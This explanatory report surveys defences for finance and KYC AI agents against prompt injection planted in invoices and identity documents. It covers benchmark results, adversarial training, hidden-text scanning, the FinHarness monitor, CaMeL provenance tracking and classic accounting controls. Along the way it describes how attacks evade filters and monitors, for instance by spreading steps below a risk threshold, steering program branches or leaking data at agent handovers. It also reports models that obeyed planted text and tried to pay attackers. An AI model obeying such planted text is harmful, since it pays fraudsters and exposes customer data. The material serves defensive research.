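Recent measurements support this view more than measurements from a year ago would have. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15, down from 5.5% with 15 attempts against the previous model, Opus 4.8. The best result for another developer's model was 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%.

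Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 environments, where professional testers had ten attempts at each attack. Without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, against 31.5% for Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, no attempt against Opus 5 succeeded. The safeguards are probes that inspect incoming material and a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to defeat both. The zero success rate came from the model and the safeguards together, so the title of The Decoder's article, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is an optimistic reading.

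Resistance has also improved a lot over time. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, and in 57.1% with safeguards. Those shares match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's July test of the same kind had 14 scenarios, and attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in only one, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

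### What a low average can hide

A company buying an invoice agent can't assume these percentages will apply to it. Claude Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the outside benchmark, with a 2.6% attack success rate within 15 attempts, but 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it in the browser test without safeguards. A model's resistance depends on the product around it and the kind of material it reads, and none of Anthropic's published tests used invoices or KYC files.

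The average can also hide a weak spot. In the test of computer use, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. Phishing emails go to clerks whose habits and suspicions differ from company to company, but every customer of an invoice product probably runs the same model with much the same instructions, so a text that works on one has a good chance of working on the rest.

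Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life, since a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every further attempt. This is a fair point for invoices, whose senders get no feedback. But anyone can buy a widely sold product and practise on their own account, which would give them many attempts that no victim sees. The company also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give developers a false sense of security, since a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one.

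OpenAI has become more cautious about filters in particular. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attacks on ChatGPT try to extract private information, and that the model's safety training usually makes it refuse. Filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, succeeded in half of the tests.

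If the model does follow a planted instruction, ChatGPT has a check that detects when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user. OpenAI relies heavily on training but doesn't recommend training alone. It advises businesses to also build the controls that a human employee in the same position would have.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

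Developers train a model to rank instructions by giving it many examples in which a document's instructions conflict with the operator's. For example, they ask the model to summarise an email that contains a different request, and reward it for finishing the summary and ignoring that request. After enough examples, it should do the same with documents it has never seen.

However, the model may learn what the examples look like instead of the underlying rule. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents handle simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The original attacks demand a forbidden action outright. The researchers rewrote them so that the same action appeared as a natural part of the work and happened a few steps later, without changing the attacker's goal or the position of the text. The attack success rate rose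 from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to rank instructions, from 14.6% to 33.3% against the filter PIGuard, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, which checks an agent's proposed actions.

The researchers' method, CoDeL, trains an attacker and a defender together over ten rounds. In each round, an attacking program searches for planted texts that still work on the current defender. For each task, it keeps a tree of choices that records the step at which the text appears, the kind of approach it takes and its wording. The program returns most often to branches that succeed and on which the defender takes longest to show any effect, but it still tries some neglected ones.

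The defender then learns from the attacks that got through. Each response receives a score with three parts:

reward = safety + progress − format penalty

The safety score is +2 when the defender recognises and refuses the attack, −0.5 when its response is unclear and −8 when the attack succeeds. The progress score is +1.2 when the defender advances the user's task, −0.15 when it makes no progress and −2.5 when it wastes the step. A badly formatted action lowers the reward by up to 0.5. Because progress is scored separately, the defender can't get the highest reward by refusing everything. When the researchers removed the progress score, the share of tasks that the defender completed under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%.

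On AgentDojo, the training cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5, a small open model, from 36.4% to 4.2%. The model also completed more ordinary tasks when there was no attack, up from 63.2% to 77.9%, whereas most of the rival defences reduced this rate. Training the attacker and defender together appears to matter. With a fixed set of attacks, the defender learned to resist nearly all of them within three rounds, had little left to learn, and was weaker in the final test, with an attack success rate of 9.7%. With a frozen defender, the attacker's success rate climbed from 27.3% to 66.2%.

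Yang and colleagues also tested the finished defender on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face, neither of which it had seen in training. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and about 17% against the next best defence. Even the lower rates would be far too high for an agent that can pay on its own. But the experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models start from a better position.

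Instruction ranking has a further problem with invoices, because an invoice is itself a request that properly states which account to pay and by when. The agent is supposed to act on some of that information, so a rule never to treat document text as instructions doesn't determine which parts it should believe. Ranking also doesn't help when the planted text contains no instructions, only false data that looks ordinary.

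### Scanning for text a person cannot see

Much planted text is invisible to human readers, who would otherwise question it. A scanner can look for such text by comparing what is stored in a file with what appears on the page, without judging what the text means. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages.

1. It divides the stored text into small blocks and notes where on the page each one belongs.
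2. A small language model compares each block with a list of ten suspicious phrases and picks out passages with a similar meaning.
3. For each suspicious block, the tool makes a picture of that part of the page and runs text recognition on it.
4. It raises an alarm if the suspicious words are in the stored text but missing from the picture.

The comparison doesn't depend on how the text was hidden, so the tool needs no list of hiding methods. It found the hidden passage in all 26 documents that Murray created to cover the known methods, and in all 113 real documents where Murray had confirmed one, most of them CVs and academic papers. In six other real documents the instructions were in plain sight, and the tool correctly did not flag them.

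Murray measured false alarms on 3,257 papers that a large machine-learning conference had accepted. The tool flagged three (about 0.092%), all wrongly, because text recognition had failed next to a harmless sentence that resembled a suspicious phrase. If that rate held for invoices, a company handling 100,000 a year would have to check about 92 false alarms, which is manageable. The scan took 68 seconds per paper on a laptop and less for short documents, so speed is not much of an obstacle.

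The detection result of 113 out of 113 is less certain than it looks, because the test favoured the tool. Murray collected most of the real documents by searching the web for typical wording, and the tool's own list contains similar wording. The list also covers phrases about recommending job candidates and accepting papers, whereas an invoice scanner would need phrases about approvals, bank details and due diligence. An attacker could avoid those too, just as most of the hidden texts in the hireEZ résumés avoided explicit instructions. Invoices are short enough that a company could drop the phrase list and compare all the text on each one, but every failure of text recognition would then raise an alarm.

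PhantomLint ignores instructions printed in plain sight by design, such as the forged board minutes in the newsroom shop. It also has nothing to compare in a photographed passport, because the image contains no stored text. It is most useful for invoices and company papers that arrive as ordinary PDFs.

### Giving the model a picture instead of text

Developers train models to follow instructions almost entirely with text, and use images mostly for description and question answering. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model should therefore be less likely to follow an instruction in an image, even one it can read perfectly. They first gave six models two harmless, contradictory instructions, one as text and one as an image. The models were between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the text.

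Their defence, called Pictionary, uses this difference. Before the model sees any outside document or tool result, ordinary software turns its text into a picture of black letters on a white background. The operator's instructions and the user's request stay as text. The picture keeps all the original wording, including any planted instructions, but the model is less likely to act on them.

The researchers tested ten models in two settings, using seven fixed attack templates in both. In the first, a user supplies a document and asks questions about it, while planted text is meant to make the model use a tool. The second is AgentDojo. For six of the models, they also pooled every successful attack text found by two automated attackers and by seven human specialists, who worked a combined 144 hours. They replayed the whole collection on AgentDojo's banking tasks and counted a task as compromised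 if any text worked. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first with plain text and then with pictures.

| Model | Supplied document, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | Banking tasks, all attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 14.3 → 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 97.6 → 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 16.7 |
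| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 | 83.3 → 31.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 → 0.0 | 14.6 → 0.0 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 77.8 → 40.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 | not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 | 100.0 → 97.8 |

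The pictures helped most with models that were easy to attack, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. They did little for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which already resisted most planted text, and almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite once attackers had time to look for weaknesses. The table also shows that fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all of them on AgentDojo even with plain text, but the pooled attacks compromised 14.3% of the banking tasks.

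On simulated customer service work, the models completed nearly as many tasks with pictures as with text. Two of the three did clearly worse at software repair, where one misread character can ruin an otherwise correct change. Zhang and colleagues expect reading errors mainly in identifiers and other exact strings, and warn that these errors can appear as confident wrong answers. The bank account number on an invoice is such a string, which is another reason to leave the account check to ordinary software.

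Pictionary gives no protection when the document is already an image, because the defence works by moving text into an image and the planted text is already in one. It therefore doesn't help with scanned PDFs and photographed passports, which are much of what KYC applicants upload. Its advantage could also shrink as models change. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 points. Developers who build agents that operate a computer through its screen may unintentionally cause the same increase.

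### FinHarness: scoring what the agent is about to do

All the methods so far act before or while the model reads, but a monitor watches what the agent then tries to do. In *FINHARNESS*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can stop a finance agent's action before it takes effect. It uses fixed rules to score risk and a second language model, the judge, to decide on each proposed step.

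One set of rules scores the request on how consequential the action is, whether the amount is large, whether the product is risky, and whether the message applies pressure or contains typical injection wording. The score falls by 30% with each further harmless message, unless the request has relied on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented approval code.

Another set of rules scores each proposed tool call, for example a transfer. It considers what permission the tool needs, whether the values look dangerous or unusual, whether the agent has already read something that contradicts the request, and whether the steps come in a strange order. An important change to the records without any earlier verification scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk of a step, *s*, is the higher of the request score and the tool call score. FinHarness then adds up the last five steps and sends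 the case to a stronger judge if

*s*(t−4) + *s*(t−3) + *s*(t−2) + *s*(t−1) + *s*(t) > 1.0

The sum matters because an attacker can keep each step from looking suspicious on its own. In the paper's example, someone presents a false 20-million-yuan invoice for consulting services and asks for approval, and each of the five steps scores 0.22. The sum is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, which crosses the limit. A judge that looked at each step separately approved the request. With FinHarness, the agent received the accumulated warning signs and referred the case to a person.

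The judge can rate a step as safe, uncertain or unsafe. FinHarness blocks unsafe steps. For uncertain ones, it shows the agent which warning signs have appeared and lets the agent refuse, change its plan, ask a person or go ahead.

Jia and colleagues tested the system on FinVault, a collection of simulated finance cases, using 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests. The agent and the cheaper judge ran on GPT-4o mini and the stronger judge on GPT-4o, both now old models.

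| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Cheaper judge at every step | 26.2% | 35.5% |
| Stronger judge at every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, strict setting | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% | 8.4% |
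| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% | 8.4% |

FinHarness stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and lost only two legitimate approvals. The last two monitors in the table blocked nearly every attack, but they also approved only 9 of the 107 legitimate requests. A company using either would have to hand almost all its legitimate requests back to staff, so the agent would save it very little. Both were general tools adapted for this test, so the originals might do better in the settings they were designed for.

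The 41.1% in the first row is low. The agent approved only 44 of the 107 legitimate requests before anyone added a monitor, so FinHarness preserved usefulness that was already limited. It also isn't clear how much the running total adds, because the difference between FinHarness and a stronger judge at every step, 15.0% against 17.8%, is only three cases and could easily be chance. The clearer gain is that FinHarness called the stronger judge 138 times, against 646 times when the same system used it for every step. However, the version with 646 calls had a significantly lower attack success rate, so making fewer calls gives up some safety.

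FinVault also shows why filters for suspicious wording work poorly in finance. LlamaFirewall, an open-source security toolkit, includes a prompt injection scanner that cleared all 311 steps it examined in the attack cases. Those attacks relied on false authority, confused identities and forged documents, and contained none of the wording typical of prompt injection.

On a larger set of 856 attacks, forged documents succeeded 7.1% of the time against FinHarness, compared with 32.1% against the cheaper judge alone. Blunt injected instructions succeeded more often against FinHarness, at 25.0% compared with 8.3%, although that group had only 24 cases. Jia and colleagues suggest adding a simple early check that rejects such instructions outright. They warn that they didn't test an attacker who knows the rules and the limit of 1.0. Such an attacker could try to spread the work over more steps to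 keep the sum below the limit.

In an invoice workflow, the request would usually come from the company's own staff and look harmless, so FinHarness would rely mostly on its scores for tool calls. The rule about missing verification could catch a payment made without calling the supplier, if the agent's record accurately shows whether anyone called. A false value is harder to catch. If the agent reads a 48,000-euro invoice as 4,800 euros, FinHarness may give the payment a lower score because the amount looks more ordinary.

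## View two: the model that reads the document should not decide

The best-defended models still sometimes follow text planted in a document, and a fraudster who sends invoices to a thousand companies can succeed even if many of the attempts fail. Some security specialists conclude that a model may read a stranger's invoice or passport but should have no way to approve the invoice, make the payment or decide whether to accept the customer.

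David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, takes this view. He advises developers to focus more on safeguards that limit what the system can do, and that contain no language model, than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He thinks lists of forbidden phrases don't work because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

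In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say builders should ensure that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs that do this to different degrees, most of which make the agent less useful. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current types of model, and recommend agents built for one application. This approach suits accounts payable, where the steps are nearly the same for every invoice.

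### A reader without tools

In this design, the model that reads a document has no tools, so it can't search, write, email or pay. It receives one document and returns an answer to the program that started it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that collects a month's invoices from a folder and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads every file and also sends the email, text in any file can redirect the email. In their version, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is then counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending an ordinary one.

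The model's answer has to fit a form. The amount must be a number, the currency must come from a list of codes, and the supplier must be one of the company's existing supplier numbers. The form has no comments field, because free text could carry an instruction to the next model. Some fields, such as a person's name, can't be this strict, but software can limit the name's length and pass it only to the screening program.

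The thresholds and the triggers for enhanced due diligence sit in a rule engine, where nothing in a document can change them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into checks of this kind. In one test, a user asks an agent to pay a bill whose file contains planted text. The text fooled the model, which tried to send money to the attacker. The check blocked the payment because it allowed only recipients the user had named or who were already in the account's transaction history. The same rule would delay payment of an honest first bill from a new supplier until the user named the supplier.

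Finally, the software limits the agent's rights to the case it is handling. When a program opens a database connection for one applicant, that connection returns only that applicant's records. The passport test lacked this control. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, keeps an invoice assistant read-only, so it can't schedule or approve a payment, and requires a person to confirm bank account details. In Quadri's system, an agent's action goes ahead only if the user's login, the policy for that action and the list of roles for that tool all permit it. A customer's own settings can tighten the default rules but not loosen them.

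### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

A form with strict fields still contains values that a fraudster may have supplied. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and no documents. It writes a short program that lists every step, including the tools to call.
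2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step needs something from a document, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and returns a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, a fixed rule inspects the labels and allows or blocks the call.

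Nikolaou and colleagues write the rule for payments as

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from a document.

Planted text can change the value that the second model returns, but it can't add a step, because the planner finished before any model opened the document. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how well this protects AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, so the fixed plan generally defeats it without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already contains a step that the attacker could misuse, such as a payment, so the defence depends on the labels.

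The fixed plan fails if the user's own request tells the agent to follow the document's instructions. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the label rules off, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, and an attack succeeded. An employee who tells an invoice agent to do whatever a supplier's letter asks would create the same problem. The labels can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer text.

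CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement such as "approval first". CaMeLoT adds support for such requirements by converting the plan into a map of all the states the program could reach. Before any tool runs, a model checker (software that searches every path for a violation) tests the order of the steps. If some path reaches the action without the approval, the planner receives that path and has to revise the plan.

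Nikolaou and colleagues tried this on an agent that handles security alerts, using seven unsafe plans. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to be beyond CaMeL, so the result shows what CaMeL can't express but gives little evidence of how often it fails. In another test, the user asked the agent to skip the approval because time was short, and CaMeLoT rejected the plan. An accounts payable department could use the same kind of rule to block every path that reaches a payment without two approvals.

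### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Only two attacks registered as successful against CaMeL in its original evaluation on AgentDojo, according to Garby and colleagues. One was a false alarm, in which the agent quoted a hotel review and triggered the benchmark's text matching. In the other, the user had asked the agent to pay what a file said, and the file was false. Debenedetti and colleagues consider that case outside what CaMeL defends against.

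It is harder to determine how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports "comparable task performance", but CaMeL did much worse in later reruns. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks three times each, with its label rules on and off, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack never finished, so its totals in the last column are smaller.

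| System | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label rules off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, label rules on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, label rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, label rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, exceptions allowed | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, exceptions allowed | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
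| Randori, no exceptions | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

With its rules on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of the harmless tasks. In Nikolaou and colleagues' runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks.

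These losses have two causes, and only the second should worry a finance department. The first is poor planning. Of the 48 tasks that CaMeL didn't complete in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and CaMeLoT failed on the same 22. Stronger models should plan better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the separation alone, without label rules, on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A company can avoid most of this loss because its invoice process rarely changes, so a programmer can write the plan once.

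The label rules cause the rest of the loss, and a better model won't remove it, because the rules depend on where a value came from. For example, if the company takes the amount from the invoice and applies the payment rule above literally, it can't pay anyone.

Designers therefore add exceptions. Randori's planner can declare in advance, before it has seen any outside data, that a value from a particular file may go into a payment. With MiMo-v2.5, this raised the number of completed tasks from 26 to 31. Across three models, two of 1,296 attempted attacks on Randori succeeded, both through such an exception. The user had asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues note that other systems of this type have the same problem, and regard it as the limit of the method.

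Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, propose stricter rules for riskier actions. Every value from an uploaded file would carry a label. Reading open data would need only a basic check. Changing something within the user's own systems would need a quick confirmation if an untrusted value was involved. An irreversible action such as a wire transfer would need the full rules and an approval with more than one proof of identity. They warn that a company with hundreds of tools needs a rule for each, and that such rules tend to become inconsistent.

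Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, tie each approval to one exact request. When an agent reads an invoice, the model gets only a reference number and a short summary, such as the supplier, the amount and the due date. It can propose sending the invoice to an approver, and a policy program then approves that specific recipient, channel and version of the invoice. A separate program carries out the action and rejects it if any detail has changed since the approval. On AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.64%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. That loss is far smaller than in most of the CaMeL reruns. However, tying approval to an exact request doesn't help if the request contains a false amount.

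### The 48,000 euro invoice under these rules

The manufacturer from the earlier example could apply the design like this:

```
fields = reader(invoice)        # supplier number, amount, account
                                # no tools, no free text
record = supplier_record(fields.supplier)

if fields.amount > 10000:
    require two approvals, each from a manager's own login
if fields.account != record.account:
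    hold until staff have cleared the new account

pay(fields.amount, record.account)    # no model can call this
```

The planted text can't make the agent skip the two approvals or the hold on the new account, because the model that reads the document has no field for reporting either as done. The text also can't misuse the agent's rights, because that model can't open other suppliers' records or send email.

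The form still accepts false values. If the model enters 4,800 instead of 48,000, the invoice avoids the two approvals, although the software then pays only 4,800. A wrong supplier number is more serious because the software then uses the wrong record for the account comparison, which makes the comparison meaningless.

CaMeL's labels would show this, because the amount and the supplier number both came from the invoice. The payment rule would block the last line, so the company would have to either allow an exception or get the values from a better source. It could take both from its own purchase order and use the invoice's figures only for comparison, but that works only if the order is genuine and correct.

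### The applicant who needs enhanced due diligence

For the property company, whose owners include a trust and a former minister, the bank could write:

```
fields = reader(ownership_papers)   # trust: yes/no, layers: 0 to 9,
                                    # country code, owners' names
score = fields.layers
if fields.trust:                          score = score + 1
if fields.country in high_risk_list:      score = score + 2

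enhanced = (score >= 3) or any owner on the political exposure list
if enhanced:
    required = sale contract, check on spouse, senior approval

open the account only when the file holds every required item
```

If the reader extracts the chart correctly, it finds two layers (the holding company and the trust), so the score is 3 and enhanced due diligence applies. The minister's name would also trigger it. Planted text can't make the agent drop the sale contract or the check on the spouse, because the rules set the list of required documents and checks. An agent that decides which further documents the bank needs, as Goldman's does, wouldn't fit this design without changes. Attempts to misuse the agent's access rights also fail, because the reader can't reach the customer database and the software that runs the rules can access only this applicant's data.

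The false value gets through more easily than with the invoice, because an ownership record that stops at the holding company contains only answers the form allows. The record scores 1, and the account opens after standard due diligence.

Labels are less useful here because the values from the ownership papers only determine which branch of the rules applies. They don't go directly into a sensitive action, as an account number goes into a payment. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, studied this weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes a program in advance, with branches for the situations it might meet. Planted content couldn't add a step, but it could deceive the model that reads the screen so that the program took a branch that suited the attacker, which they call branch steering. A bank's rules have to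 include a branch without enhanced checks, because most applicants belong there.

The bank could let the label block any decision that depends on the applicant's papers, but then a person would have to confirm nearly every case. Or it could use a one-way rule, in which values from the papers may add checks but never remove them. That wouldn't help here, because the false record leaves out the trust and the minister, so nothing in it would trigger an added check. The bank could instead start every applicant at enhanced due diligence and lower the level only on outside evidence, but then it would do its most expensive work for customers who don't need it.

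Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar result with software that screens job applicants. A separate reader turns each résumé into fixed fields, such as years of experience, so one applicant can't damage another's chances. Planted text can still make the reader report experience that the applicant doesn't have. The paper suggests linking each value to the passage it came from, so that a person can check it. This works well for false values, but if the reader has left the trust out, there is no value to link, and the analyst would have to look at the ownership chart itself.

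### When one agent passes text to another

Many KYC products divide the work among several agents, and the separation can break when one agent hands over to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no label rules. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and the database contained planted text. The coordinating and reading agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary inside its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole instruction as the user's request and also sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

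Each agent kept instructions separate from data internally, but this control failed at the handover between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL so that an instruction to another agent can't include anything that came from a tool. Values from documents travel in a separate channel, and the receiving planner can use them by name but can't read them. They tested five models with 949 attacked tasks each. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channel. Every attack that got past the individual protection succeeded at a handover.

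Most of the improvement came from older models. Without any protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune. A bank whose document agent writes a free-text summary for its risk agent has the same weakness as the test system. Typed fields would remove it, as long as none of them allows free-text notes.

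### Keeping language models away from identity documents

Bulatov, the chief technology officer of OCR Studio, takes the stricter position that a language model should never see a raw identity document, even if it has no tools, and that access to tools should never depend on anything taken from the document. He regards reading a passport as a verification task, which should be predictable, easy to audit and isolated from everything else. He thinks conventional text recognition meets that standard because it doesn't interpret the words it extracts as instructions.

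OCR Studio sells text recognition for identity documents, so Bulatov's company would gain if banks followed his advice. By his own account, the text recognition in the passport test worked correctly and passed the planted text on to the agent. Text recognition therefore protects a bank only if no language model with access to tools reads the output later.

The strict position is convincing for passports. They have a standard layout, and the machine-readable strip includes check digits, which reveal many reading errors. A bank gives up little by reading them with conventional software, and it removes the risk that a model will follow instructions on the page.

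Text recognition alone is much less practical for the rest of a company's file. The property company would submit certificates, a trust deed, an ownership chart that may be a drawing, and a long sale contract. Text recognition can extract the words in the chart, but not which company owns which. Someone would have to write a template for each layout, or an analyst would have to read every document. Invoices raise the same problem, since each supplier designs its own. An isolated language model that fills in a strict form handles this variety much better and can do little harm beyond entering a false value.

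Strict forms also have limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that a medical chatbot with a fixed format for symptoms keeps most of its usefulness only if the symptoms fit the format. Evidence of where a customer's wealth came from often doesn't fit a fixed format, because assessing it takes judgement. A bank could limit a model to answering "plausible" or "not plausible", but planted text could still change the answer, as it did in Snyk's credit test.

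For this part of the file, Bulatov's rule means that an analyst reads the contract. The bank would then give up some of the savings it wanted from agents, because this analysis is the largest single part of the work in McKinsey's breakdown. A model could still point the analyst to the passages to read first. It could not close the case, but planted text could lead it to leave out the page that mattered.

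## View three: rely on independent financial checks and human sign-off

Even if the document reader has no access to tools, a fraudster can still try to get a false value into a field. Finance departments faced that problem long before they had AI agents, because forged invoices and borrowed passports deceive honest clerks too. Supporters of the third view treat an agent like a clerk whom a document may deceive. They care little whether the deception uses planted text, a forged letterhead or an ordinary lie, as long as the company has a check that doesn't depend on the document or on whoever read it.

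COSO, a committee of five US accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework to language models and advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. When the stakes are high, it also advises keeping the AI's help separate from the authoritative decision. In one of its examples, an AI system matches bookkeeping entries to their supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the system's output, the company is relying on the AI and needs stronger evidence that it works. If someone repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries, the company is not relying on the AI.

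Prevention matters because victims rarely recover all the stolen money. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate treasury staff, surveyed more than 400 people about payments fraud. *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) reports that only 30% of victims recovered more than three quarters of the money and 20% recovered nothing. AFP concludes that following set procedures now protects a company better than relying on staff to spot fraud, because fraudsters use language models to write flawless emails and staff can no longer count on spelling mistakes. The same reasoning applies to an agent reading an invoice. The payment should be safe even if the agent doesn't recognise the deception.

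### Checks on an invoice

Matching compares three records: the purchasing department's order, the warehouse's delivery record and the supplier's invoice. Suppose the manufacturer's 48,000 euro invoice is for 400 parts at 120 euros each. Ordinary software can pass it only if both of these conditions hold:

|invoiced price − ordered price| ≤ tolerance

invoiced quantity ≤ delivered quantity − quantity already invoiced

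If the agent records the total as 4,800 euros for 400 parts, the price works out to 12 euros per part and the invoice fails. If it records 40 parts at 120 euros, the invoice passes as a partial bill, but the company pays only 4,800 euros. The second condition also stops a supplier from billing the same delivery twice. Matching therefore protects against false amounts and invented invoices, as long as the agent can't write to the order or the delivery record. It doesn't detect a changed bank account, because neither record normally contains account details. It is also weak for services such as consulting, where no warehouse records a delivery and the person who commissioned the work has to confirm it.

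Companies also bar employees who can change a supplier's bank details from releasing payments, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US government's audit office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, includes this segregation of duties among the basic control activities. It limits the misuse of an AI agent's permissions, because an agent with only one of the two can't both redirect a supplier's account and send money there. A company can easily lose this protection when it automates, either by giving one agent both permissions or by running two agents on the same model and letting both read the same invoice, so that one planted text reaches both. COSO would also separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output.

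When a supplier announces a new bank account, someone should call the supplier on a number the company already has. The call catches a false account number. If every edit to the supplier's record waits for the call, it also catches an agent that has misused its editing rights. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) gives examples of what happens without the call. One organisation made three payments totalling 150,000 dollars after a seemingly routine request from a trusted supplier, and recovered 915 dollars. In several incidents staff skipped the call or accepted confirmation by email, sometimes in the same thread as the fraudster's request.

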